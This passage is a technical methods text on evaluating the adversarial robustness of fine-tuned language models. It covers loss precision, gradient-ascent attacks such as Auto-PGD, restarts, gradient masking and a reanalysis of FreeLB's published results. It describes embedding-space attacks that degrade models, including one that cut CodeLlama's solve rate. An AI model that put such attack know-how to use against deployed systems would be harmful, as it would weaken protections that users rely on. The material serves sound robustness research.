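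**Lost precision.** On RTE, the median clean loss of the ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa was 0.00045, which corresponds to a logit margin of 7.7. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, explain why standard code handles such losses badly. To obtain ln(1 + e^(−m)) it first adds e^(−m) to 1, and a computer stores numbers near 1 much more coarsely than numbers near 0. Above a certain margin the sum rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to exactly 0. The threshold depends on the number format:

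| Format | Margin above which the loss becomes 0 |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits, common for large models) | 5.5 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 |

In bfloat16, the loss of that median text would be computed as zero, even if its true value doubled, so a measurement in this format could show no increase for most texts. The 32-bit format is accurate enough for a loss of 0.00045, but at a margin of 14 its rounding error can already reach about 7% of the loss.

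The solution is to compute the margin first and then apply log1p, a standard function that evaluates ln(1 + x) accurately for small x. Barron and colleagues give a version for any number of labels, which stays accurate up to margins of about 88. If the model runs in bfloat16, converting the logits to 32 bits just before the loss only partly fixes the problem, because the logits have already been rounded. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/64.

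### What dividing by the norm repairs

With two labels, the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, the probability of the wrong label, which is about 0.00045 for the median RTE text. A search that multiplied the raw gradient by a fixed number would take steps about 1,100 times shorter for that text than at the decision boundary, and would barely move. Dividing the gradient by its norm removes this factor.

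Pintor and colleagues retested a defence that tries to detect adversarial images. The original evaluation used 50 steps without normalisation and reported that the model withstood the attack on 77% of images. With normalisation and 100 steps, the figure fell to 1%. They changed both settings together, so normalisation may not account for all of the difference.

Normalisation corrects only the length of a step, and rounding can also distort its direction. Barron and colleagues show that above the threshold margin, the part of the gradient that comes from the correct label's score becomes exactly zero, while the parts from the other labels remain nonzero. With two labels, the gradient then points in the direction that raises the wrong label's score fastest, regardless of the effect on the correct label's score. Dividing by the norm produces a full-length step in this faulty direction.

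*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rescaling the logits before computing the cross-entropy. The method divides all logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiplies them by a constant chosen to keep rounding error small. On three image datasets, this led to stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy.

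If the whole gradient rounds to zero, the division produces an invalid number. Depending on the code, every later comparison with the best loss may then fail silently, so the program reports an increase of zero. Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for gradients with zero norm before running a search. Normalisation also doesn't help with local maxima or gradient masking, where gradients exist but mislead the search.

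### Better control of the step size

Several variants change how the search uses its gradients. Momentum adds part of the previous move to each new one, which reduces zigzagging. Adam, an optimiser mostly used for training, also divides each entry of the gradient by a running average of that entry's recent size. In tests on image classifiers that limited the change to each pixel separately, Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results and was less sensitive to the step size. The case for Adam is weaker when the limit applies to the norm of the whole change. The steepest direction then moves each entry in proportion to its gradient, but Adam at first moves all entries by similar amounts.

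A step-size schedule lets the search cross the ball with large steps, then settle with small ones. Gowal and colleagues usually start with a step size of 0.1 and divide it by ten halfway through the search and again at three quarters. They stress that such values need tuning for each model. This makes it harder to compare models, because a model will look less robust if its search is better tuned.

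Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed Auto-PGD to avoid this tuning. The user chooses only the number of steps. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball, and each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

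- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After each halving, the search continues from the best point so far. The checkpoints become more frequent. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search explores the ball with long steps early on and refines the best point later. In the one-dimensional example, where the search jumped between 0.4 and 0.9, the best loss would stop improving and the rule would shorten the step.

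When the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited, the gradient should again be scaled to length 1 at each step. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) gives a version of Auto-PGD that does this and returns the best point over all steps and restarts, so this version can replace the inner loop of the pseudocode.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with searches at seven fixed step sizes on four image classifiers. Auto-PGD reached the highest average cross-entropy loss for every number of steps they tried, while the fixed-step searches tended to level off too early. This result is the most relevant to ΔL_max because it concerns the loss itself. Their other comparisons use robust accuracy, the share of examples that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found.

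### Other losses to climb

A search can follow the gradient of one function, called a surrogate loss, while recording the value of another. The simplest surrogate is the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, or the negative of the logit margin. It involves no exponentials, so it avoids the rounding problems of cross-entropy.

With two labels, the margin loss and cross-entropy have their maximum at the same point, because cross-entropy always rises as the margin falls. Their normalised gradients are also identical, so in exact arithmetic the two searches follow the same path. RTE, CoLA and MRPC each have two labels, so for these tasks it seems best to maximise the margin loss and convert the lowest margin into a cross-entropy loss at the end.

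With three or more labels, the two surrogates can differ. Croce and Hein also introduced a third, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant doesn't change this ratio, so an overconfident model's large logits don't by themselves weaken the search. DLR needs at least three labels, so it is undefined for the three tasks above.

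The choice of surrogate can matter a great deal for a single model. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of small photographs whose cross-entropy gradients were almost all exactly zero. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, close to the 81.30% on clean images, while a version based on DLR reduced it to 41.16%. On average, the differences were smaller. Over 43 image classifiers, they compared Auto-PGD with the best fixed-step setting, using 100 steps and five restarts for each. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger search:

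| Loss climbed | Best fixed-step setting | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

These figures date from 2020 and come from models trained to resist perturbations with a separate limit on each pixel. Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the three losses for models trained with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, which is closer to the usual setting of ΔL_max. Auto-PGD still gave the best result most often.

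### One target label per restart

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted method chooses a different wrong label at each restart and maximizes only that label's score minus the correct label's score. They explain the benefit with a linear classifier that has one input and three labels. Moving the input to the right raises the first wrong label's score relative to the correct label's, but never enough to overtake it. Moving the input to the left lets the second wrong label overtake the correct one. An ordinary search that starts on the right moves further right and fails, so two random restarts succeed only 75% of the time. With one restart for each wrong label, the search always succeeds.

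They prove that this holds for any model that is exactly linear within the neighbourhood, provided the neighbourhood is convex, as a ball is, and there are at least as many restarts as wrong labels. Deep networks are only approximately linear, so the method has no such guarantee for them.

MultiTargeted's measured gains were modest. With equal computation, it lowered the robust accuracy of one well-known classifier of small photographs to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for the ordinary search, and that of another to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the ordinary search did slightly better, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the digit model being far from linear, which makes many restarts more useful than a choice of targets. With two labels, there is only one wrong label to target,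 so the method reduces to a search on the margin loss.

With more labels, MultiTargeted can also miss the quantity that ΔL_max measures. Its aim is misclassification, and the point that best achieves this need not have the highest cross-entropy. Take a linear model with three labels, a radius of 1 and two inputs, in which the wrong labels' scores relative to the correct one are

−0.9 + 0.707(a + b) and −0.9 + 0.707(a − b)

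The clean loss is 0.595. Targeting the first wrong label leads to (0.707, 0.707), where the relative scores are 0.1 and −0.9. The model gives a wrong answer there, with a loss of 0.921. At (1, 0) both relative scores are −0.19, so the answer is still correct, but the loss is higher, at 0.974, because both wrong labels take substantial probability from the correct one. ΔL_max is therefore 0.379, compared with an increase of 0.326 at the misclassified point.

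Results on images also suggest that the two goals can diverge. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the cross-entropy along search paths for clothing-image classifiers. The average paths looked similar for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

Surrogates designed to find misclassifications can still help find ΔL_max, as long as the program scores every point by its cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues' general algorithm already separates the function to climb from the function to record. Its option to stop at the first misclassification has to be off, since the loss may rise much further after the answer changes. It also makes sense to finish with some steps on cross-entropy, starting from the best point found. In the three-label example, these steps would move the search from (0.707, 0.707) towards (1, 0).

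## How many steps and restarts are enough

Qin and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation for a neural network exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. A practical number of steps therefore can't guarantee the maximum. One can still check whether more steps or restarts raise the result. If they don't, the search has converged, though possibly to a value below the true maximum.

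### The 100-start check

Before comparing models, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the result depends on the random start. They ran the search from 100 random perturbations, with a step size of 0.005 and a radius of 1% of ‖X‖, on RoBERTa models trained with and without FreeLB, the adversarial training method their paper introduces. The runs converged to "almost the same value". They concluded that the search reliably finds ΔL_max for these models, and from then on ran it once per text, for 2,000 steps.

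The check is reassuring, but Zhu and colleagues say only that the 100 values were "almost the same", without giving their spread or the number of texts they tried. The standard deviations in their appendix measure differences between texts, not between restarts on one text. The spread between restarts matters because the loss increases are so small. The median increase for ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa on RTE is 0.00051, so two runs on such a text could differ by only 0.0005 even though one result is twice the other.

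A bigger problem is that the check may not have covered radii as large as those in the published comparison. For that comparison, Zhu and colleagues chose a separate radius for each text. They started slightly above the limit used in training (0.15 on RTE, 0.2 on CoLA and 0.4 on MRPC) and reduced it until a reference model classified the text correctly under attack. A radius of 1% of ‖X‖ reaches 0.4 only if ‖X‖ is at least 40, and they give no values of ‖X‖.

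Even perfect agreement between runs at one radius may be no evidence about a larger radius. For example, the two-entry loss worked through by hand earlier, 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.5b², has two local maxima at a radius of 1, with rises of 0.641 and 0.450. If the steps are small and the starts are spread evenly over the disc, a little over 40% of runs end at the lower one. At any radius below 0.54, the lower maximum does not exist, so every run ends at the same point.

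### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose a share p of random starts leads to the highest maximum for a given text. One run misses it with probability 1 − p, and r independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^r. The chance of finding it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^r

For 95% certainty, the number of restarts grows roughly as 3/p:

| Share of starts that reach the highest maximum | Restarts for 95% certainty | Gradient steps per text, at 2,000 per run |
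|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 58,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 598,000 |

In the toy classifier of Gowal and colleagues, two restarts succeed 75% of the time, so p, the chance that a single restart succeeds, is 0.5. They also illustrate a harder version in which two restarts succeed only 25% of the time. There p is about 0.13, and a 95% chance of success would take 21 restarts.

They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three labels. When a misclassification existed within the limits, an ordinary search with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases. When only one of the two wrong labels was reachable, the figure fell to 92.39%. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers typically have few reachable wrong labels. A fixed number of restarts may therefore underestimate the damage most for the better models, which would exaggerate their advantage. This effect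 needs at least three labels, so it does not arise on RTE, CoLA or MRPC.

By the same formula, if a share q of starts led to a different value, all 100 runs in the 100-start check would miss it with probability (1 − q)^100, which is 5% when q is about 0.03. Agreement among 100 starts therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of starts lead to a different value for that text. It doesn't limit how high the loss is at the points those other starts would reach.

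A single run is probably enough for a median. If the texts in the comparison behaved like those in the check, a single run would fall short on at most about 7 of the 227 RTE texts, and the median would barely change. But a mean, or the largest increase over all texts, could change a lot.

The share p also varies between texts, and using its average leads to too few restarts. If every start succeeds on half of the texts and one start in ten succeeds on the other half, the average p is 0.55, for which the formula suggests four restarts. But four restarts find the highest maximum on only 67% of the texts. The number of restarts should be based on p for the difficult texts.

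### Many maxima with similar losses

Mądry and colleagues ran the largest restart experiment, using classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs and limiting the change to each pixel separately. For each of their example images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starts and continued each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers, for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

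The runs found different maxima. These were about as far apart as expected for two random points in the neighbourhood. For a limit of this kind, that is about 41% of the longest distance across it. The directions from the original image to the maxima were almost at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

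This helps in estimating ΔL_max, which depends only on the height of the maximum, not its location. With 100,000 starts, the 95% upper bound on the share of starts that lead elsewhere falls to 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated maxima with much higher losses could exist, but argue that gradient methods would rarely find them. That is a reasonable argument about attackers who use gradients, but it doesn't help someone who wants the true maximum.

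It is also uncertain how far the result applies to text models, since the published histograms cover only a handful of images. Results from other image classifiers show that the concentration is not a general property of neural networks.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a search that follows the gradients misses large loss increases, so the model looks more robust than it is. This can happen because the gradients round to zero, or because the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at a point predicts the loss accurately only over a tiny distance.

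Adversarial training can produce such a surface if its own search is too short. Qin and colleagues trained the same photograph classifier against searches of different lengths, then attacked each version with 200 steps per run and 20 random starts:

| Search steps in training | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.9% | 87.7% |
| 8 | 46.0% | 87.2% |
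| 16 | 46.1% | 86.8% |

Training against one or two steps had made those short searches fail without removing the adversarial examples. The change between two and four steps is abrupt, which is relevant to Zhu and colleagues' work because they trained with three steps on RTE, CoLA and MRPC, both for FreeLB and for the standard adversarial training they compared it with. Qin and colleagues did not test three steps, and fine-tuned text models may behave differently from image classifiers. Checking every adversarially trained model in the comparison with restarts would still have been worthwhile.

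The local-linearity measure γ can reveal a jagged loss surface. It was roughly a hundred times larger for the networks trained with one or two steps than for those trained with four or more. A large estimate of γ is solid evidence of a problem, but a small one may only mean that the search used to estimate γ missed the gap between the loss and its linear approximation, since that search can also fail on a jagged surface.

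For the same reason, their bound ΔL_max ≤ ε‖G‖ + γ is guaranteed only with the true γ, not an estimate. γ would also have to be much smaller for the bound to be useful on the text tasks, since a value of 0.1 is about 200 times the median loss increase for ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa on RTE.

A weak search can reverse the ranking of two models. Qin and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which keeps the loss surface nearly linear. The adversarially trained model had higher robust accuracy under the weaker of two attacks (54.43% against 53.32%) but lower robust accuracy under the stronger one (48.79% against 51.14%). The stronger attack also targeted each wrong label separately, so the attacks differed in more than search length.

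#### Logit pairing

The most striking case began with *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, in which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar logits to pairs of images. One version pairs each image with its adversarial counterpart. Another, clean logit pairing, needs less computation because it uses only unmodified images, and they found it competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. A related method, logit squeezing, keeps the logits small.

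Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained digit classifiers with the two cheap methods and attacked 1,000 images with increasing effort. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and each could change by up to 76.5. These are the robust accuracies they found:

| Training | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
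|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first drop occurred partly because the default search could not cross each pixel's allowed range. The range is 153 wide, and forty steps of 2.55 cover only 102. The second drop came from restarts alone. For about a third of the images, the logit-squeezing model withstood one long run but not 10,000 runs.

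Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single images, much as Mądry and colleagues had done. For some images, only rare starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong answer. If one start in 1,000 reaches such a loss, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 restarts will. The final losses in the 100-start check would then usually be close together but far too low.

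A stronger attack can change which model appears more robust. Kannan and colleagues released a classifier trained with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Under an attack with 10 steps and one start, its robust accuracy was 31.8%, above the 25.5% of an adversarially trained model. With 400 larger steps and 100 starts, its robust accuracy fell to 3.6%, below the other model's 16.3%. Mosbach and colleagues recommend trying a full grid of step sizes and step counts, then adding many restarts.

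Some searches may need fewer than 10,000 restarts. The adversarially trained digit model lost only about 7 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest attack. But nobody can tell from a short search alone whether a model is like this one.

When several models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, the worst perturbation found for one can serve as an extra test for masking in the others. It has the right shape for all of them, so it can be shortened to the radius if necessary and each model's loss there computed with one forward pass. If a perturbation borrowed from another model raises the loss more than the model's own search did, that search failed to find the largest increase.

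### The cost of 2,000 steps

Zhu and colleagues compared the training methods on 1,432 texts (227 from RTE, 850 from CoLA and 355 from MRPC). One run of 2,000 steps per text takes about 2.9 million forward-backward passes for each training method.

Training for three epochs on the roughly 2,500 training examples of RTE takes about 7,500 forward-backward passes. Measuring ΔL_max on the 227 RTE texts takes 454,000, about 60 times as many. A GPU that processes 100 texts per second would need about eight hours for the full 2.9 million passes.

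That is affordable once, but the number multiplies quickly:

- Three training methods need 8.6 million passes.
- Two sets of radii, one for each of two reference models, double this to 17.2 million, not counting the searches that determine the radii.
- Repeating the first measurement with 100 restarts would take 286 million passes for a single training method.

Searches on different texts are independent, so they can run together in batches. The code must then divide each text's gradient by its own norm. Dividing by the norm of the whole batch would produce tiny steps for texts on which the model is confident, because their gradients are much smaller.

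Many of the 2,000 steps may be unnecessary. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps on their image models. If 200 steps were enough for RoBERTa, the number of passes would fall to 286,400, and ten restarts would fit within the original number of passes. Zhu and colleagues do not report how the loss changed over the 2,000 steps, so their paper doesn't show whether fewer would be enough.

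### Step counts in recent work

Recent searches on language models have used very different budgets, partly because they serve different aims. Tai (2026), in *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, attacked the embeddings of 20 programming prompts given to the code-writing model CodeLlama-7B. The search took 30 steps, let each embedding entry change by up to 0.5, and mapped the result back to the nearest tokens. The share of problems the model solved fell from 75% to 15%.

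The whole search took 600 steps, while Zhu and colleagues used 2.9 million. Tai repeated the search to rule out a faulty implementation, but with the same 30 steps and the same radius. The repeat confirms that the attack works, but not that it had converged. This matters little for a finding of severe damage, because more steps could only have found worse damage. If the model had still solved 75% of the problems, that result after only 30 steps would have been weak evidence of robustness.

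The number of steps can matter a lot for gradient searches in embedding space. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses gradients to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. The share of exact reconstructions rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000, with smaller gains after about 1,000. Matching a target is a different task from raising a loss, so these step counts don't transfer directly, but they make it risky to assume without testing that a few hundred steps are enough.

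Searches used in training are often much shorter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains against an adversary that adjusts internal variables, instead of embeddings, to raise a reconstruction error. The adversary takes three steps per batch, continuing from its previous position. Evaluation uses a new search with more steps, in case the training adversary got stuck at a poor local maximum. It makes sense to do the same when measuring ΔL_max, because a model may have adapted to the short search used in its training.

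Some studies have checked restarts but not steps. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two types of attention in image models and image–text models. With three random starts per input, the attack succeeded more often, but the same type of attention still looked more vulnerable. This supports the comparison, though three starts are likely to find the highest maximum only when most starts lead to it.

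*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) varied the number of steps and restarts. With ten steps, the rankings of 20 encoders from one restart and from five had a correlation above 0.97. But over 42 cases, the robustness score from ten steps and one restart had almost no correlation (0.03) with how much that score changed at 200 steps and five restarts, so one can't simply apply a standard correction to a score from a short search.

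Recording when each search succeeds also helps. Durgule noted the step at which each image was first misclassified in a 20-step search. An ordinarily trained model misclassified images almost at once. A model adversarially trained at the same radius as the attack misclassified some images early and others only after many steps. If new misclassifications still appear near the end, the search is too short. For ΔL_max, the equivalent is the step at which each text reached its highest loss.

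### A protocol for measuring and reporting

No published number of steps or restarts suits every model, so it is sensible to set both separately for each model, using a small sample. The numbers below are suggestions, not established standards.

1. Draw a pilot sample of about 50 texts per model. Include some with small logit margins, since their losses can rise most. Use the largest radius planned for the study, because a check at a smaller one may miss additional maxima.
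2. Try several step sizes with one start per text, and keep the one that gives the highest losses. Gowal and colleagues likewise advise tuning the step size with a single start before spending the remaining computation on restarts.
3. Double the number of steps until two doublings in a row raise the result by less than 1% on nearly all texts. With a fixed step size, a single run of 2,000 steps is enough for this, because the highest loss after 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps is already on record. Methods that adapt the step size to the planned length, such as Auto-PGD, need a separate run for each length.
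4. Run about 30 restarts on each pilot text. This gives a 96% chance of finding a maximum that one start in ten reaches. Count the share of runs that come within 1% of the best result, and use the texts with the lowest shares to choose the number of restarts for the full measurement. The true share may be lower still if all 30 runs missed the highest maximum.
5. Repeat the search on the pilot texts at a larger radius. The result must not be lower than at the smaller radius, because the larger neighbourhood contains the smaller one. If it is, the search has failed.

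The larger-radius check can also use a known answer. Suppose the model confidently gives a different label to a second text X′ with the same number of tokens. If the radius is ‖X′ − X‖, the neighbourhood of X contains X′, so ΔL_max is at least L(f(X′), y) − L(f(X), y), where y is the correct label of X. Computing this lower bound takes two forward passes. If the search returns a smaller value, either the program is faulty or following the gradient doesn't lead to the higher loss. Passing this check doesn't prove that the search works at a small radius.

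These checks can take about as much compute as the original approach. Suppose the pilot sample shows that 500 steps and three restarts are enough. The 2,000-step runs on 50 texts take 100,000 passes, the 30 restarts of 500 steps take 750,000, and the full measurement on 1,432 texts takes 2,148,000. The total is 3.0 million, not counting the step-size trials and the larger-radius check. One run of 2,000 steps on every text takes 2.9 million and does not measure the spread between starts.

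If the search doesn't converge on the pilot texts, one can either use more computation or report the result only as a lower bound on the largest loss increase. A difference between two models' lower bounds is weak evidence that one is more robust.

A reader needs the following details to judge a published value:

- the radius for each text, both as an absolute number and as a fraction of ‖X‖
- the step size, number of steps, number of restarts and distribution of the random starts, for each model if they differ
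- the share of pilot texts whose result rose by more than 1% when the steps doubled
- the spread between restarts on the same text, relative to the highest value, with its median and its worst case over the pilot texts
- the result of the larger-radius check

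## Comparing fine-tuned models fairly

A converged search gives one number for one text and one model. To compare two models' robustness, a researcher has to choose the texts, set a radius for each and summarize hundreds of numbers. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2019 for three fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large, and their training method, FreeLB, ranked as the most robust on RTE, CoLA and MRPC. Their data support FreeLB's lead over ordinary fine-tuning much better than its lead over standard adversarial training.

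### Three ways to fine-tune RoBERTa

Zhu and colleagues' three versions all start from the same pre-trained model and have exactly the same architecture. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones, lists using identical architectures as one way to make such a comparison fair.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes one forward and one backward pass on the clean embeddings, then updates the parameters. Standard adversarial training, which Zhu and colleagues call PGD after its search method, first takes K ascent steps to find a damaging perturbation. It then updates the parameters once, using only the parameter gradient at the final perturbation (*RanAT4BIE*, 2025).

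FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", also uses the points along the way. The backward pass that yields the gradient with respect to δ can yield the gradient with respect to the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD training throws these parameter gradients away during the search, and FreeLB averages them:

```
for each batch:
    δ = random start within the radius
    total = 0
    repeat K times:
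        run one forward and backward pass at X + δ
        total = total + (parameter gradient) / K
        δ = δ after one projected ascent step
    parameters = parameters - learning rate * total
```

The effect resembles training on a batch K times as large, with K perturbed copies of every text. An earlier method, FreeAT, also used the free gradients but updated the parameters after every ascent step, so each perturbation was computed with parameters that had since changed. FreeLB avoids this problem by updating the parameters once, after the last ascent step.

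Zhu and colleagues write the FreeLB objective as

min over θ of E [ (1/K) × sum over t = 0, …, K − 1 of max over δ_t in I_t of L(f_θ(X + δ_t), y) ]

where I_t contains the perturbations that lie within the radius ε and also within αt of the random start, α being the step size. For t = 0 that is just the random start itself. The perturbation after the last ascent step never enters the average.

With three steps of 0.03 on RTE, FreeLB trains on the random start and on points up to 0.03 and 0.06 away from it. PGD training uses a single point up to 0.09 away. The radius is 0.15, so even PGD training does not search the whole neighbourhood. Three steps cover at most 0.075 on CoLA, where the radius is 0.2, and 0.12 on MRPC, where it is 0.4. The 2,000-step search that measures ΔL_max can go much further than either training method.

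Zhu and colleagues report that FreeLB gives a smaller ΔL_max than PGD training, even though PGD training minimizes the clean loss plus a three-step estimate of the maximum loss increase. They argue that FreeLB makes the model robust under up to K different norm limits instead of one, and they cite Qin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training with few steps can leave a very uneven loss surface.

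### Which texts and which radii

The comparison includes only texts that all three models classify correctly. These make up 227 of the 277 texts in the development set (labelled texts held back from training) for RTE, 850 of 1,043 for CoLA and 355 of 408 for MRPC. Zhu and colleagues used this restriction to limit the influence of outliers. Even a model with perfect accuracy has some texts close to its decision boundary, and these could make it look more vulnerable than it is.

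They then set a radius for each text with the help of a reference model:

1. Start with a radius slightly above the one used in training.
2. Attack the reference model on this text with a 2,000-step search.
3. If the reference model gives a wrong answer, reduce the radius by a fixed amount and attack again.
4. Stop when the reference model still answers correctly, and use this radius for all three models.

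Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the reference model. The radius shrinks where the reference model is fragile, until that fragility no longer shows. But it stays large where another model is fragile and the reference model is not, so the other model's loss can rise steeply.

To offset the reference model's advantage, they ran the comparison twice, once with the FreeLB model as reference and once with the PGD model. The ordinarily fine-tuned model was never the reference, so it never had the advantage. Fixing one radius in advance for every text would have removed the problem without any reference model.

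### The published medians

Zhu and colleagues summarise each model by its median over the texts. In units of 0.0001 nats, the results are:

| Task | Training | Median increase, FreeLB as reference | Median increase, PGD as reference | Median clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| RTE | PGD | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| RTE | FreeLB | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 6.1 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
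| CoLA | PGD | 128.2 | 130.1 | 436.1 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.4 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 102 | 102 | 19 |
| MRPC | PGD | 57 | 57 | 54 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 36 | 36 | 27 |

FreeLB has the smallest median increase in every comparison. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust "in most cases", including on tasks such as CoLA and MRPC, where its clean loss is higher than the ordinary model's.

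Changing the reference model made almost no difference. On MRPC, the medians are the same to the last published digit. On RTE, the PGD model's median rose slightly when it became the reference and FreeLB's fell, the reverse of the expected advantage. Both reference models probably withstood the search at the starting radius on most texts, so those texts had the same radius in both runs. If so, the swap hardly tests the median, because it mainly affects the fragile texts, which the median doesn't reflect.

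### The spread behind the medians

The appendix of the FreeLB paper gives a standard deviation for each median. In nats, they are:

| Task | Reference model | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | FreeLB | 1.51 | 1.01 | 0.16 |
| RTE | PGD | 1.43 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| CoLA | PGD | 1.41 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| MRPC | FreeLB | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| MRPC | PGD | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

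For the ordinary model on RTE, the standard deviation is about 3,000 times the median. A few texts could produce a ratio this large. If the loss rose by 8 on eight of the 227 texts and hardly at all on the rest, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 and the mean about 0.28, more than 500 times the median.

On RTE and MRPC, the model used to set the radii has the smallest standard deviation of loss increases. The procedure guarantees that this model's standard deviation is small. With two labels, a correct answer means a loss below 0.693, so the model's loss increases all lie between 0 and 0.693, and their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.35. FreeLB's standard deviation of 0.16 on RTE is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

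A fair comparison uses each adversarially trained model's values under the other's radii. These are 1.01, 0.13 and 0.32 on the three tasks for the PGD model, and 1.11, 0.62 and 0.60 for the FreeLB model. The two sets of radii differ, but the ordinary model's spread is similar under both, which suggests they are about equally demanding. On its most fragile texts, the FreeLB model does not look more robust than the PGD model, and it may be less robust on CoLA and MRPC.

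If none of the loss increases is negative, the largest must be at least twice their standard deviation. In every task, FreeLB's loss therefore rose by at least 1.2 on at least one text under the PGD model's radii. That is well above 0.693, so in each task FreeLB misclassified at least one text within a radius at which the PGD model still answered correctly.

### From loss to logit margin

The clean losses in the table of medians differ widely between models. On CoLA, the PGD model's median clean loss is 84 times the ordinary model's. The same fall in the logit margin raises the loss far more when a model is less confident, so part of the ranking may reflect differences in confidence.

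With two labels, one can convert each loss back to a margin. If the clean loss is l, then e^l − 1 = e^(−m), so the margin is m = −ln(e^l − 1). The same formula gives the margin at the worst point, where the loss is l + Δ. Subtracting the two gives the fall in the margin:

d = ln[(e^(l+Δ) − 1) / (e^l − 1)]

For small losses this is close to ln(1 + Δ/l), so what counts is the increase relative to the clean loss. For the ordinary model on RTE, ln(1 + 5.1/4.5) is 0.76. Zhu and colleagues do not report margins. The values below come from applying the formula to their medians, with FreeLB as the reference model:

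| Task | Training | Clean margin | Fall in margin | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Ordinary | 7.71 | 0.76 | 9.8% |
| RTE | PGD | 7.39 | 0.56 | 7.6% |
| RTE | FreeLB | 7.80 | 0.55 | 7.0% |
| CoLA | Ordinary | 7.56 | 0.78 | 10.3% |
| CoLA | PGD | 3.11 | 0.26 | 8.5% |
| CoLA | FreeLB | 7.24 | 0.18 | 2.5% |
| MRPC | Ordinary | 6.27 | 1.86 | 29.6% |
| MRPC | PGD | 5.22 | 0.72 | 13.9% |
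| MRPC | FreeLB | 5.91 | 0.85 | 14.4% |

FreeLB still does better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three tasks, though by a smaller factor on RTE and MRPC. It keeps a clear lead over PGD training only on CoLA. The PGD model has the smaller fall on MRPC, and the two are so close on RTE that rounding in the published medians could reverse their order.

The largest change is for the PGD model on CoLA. Its median loss increase is 21 times the ordinary model's, but its margin falls only a third as far. It looks fragile in the original table mainly because it is much less confident than the ordinary model.

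The last column gives the fall as a share of the clean margin. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes both by the same factor, so the share does not depend on the model's temperature. By this measure, the PGD and FreeLB models are nearly equal on MRPC, and the PGD model's advantage over the ordinary model on CoLA is small.

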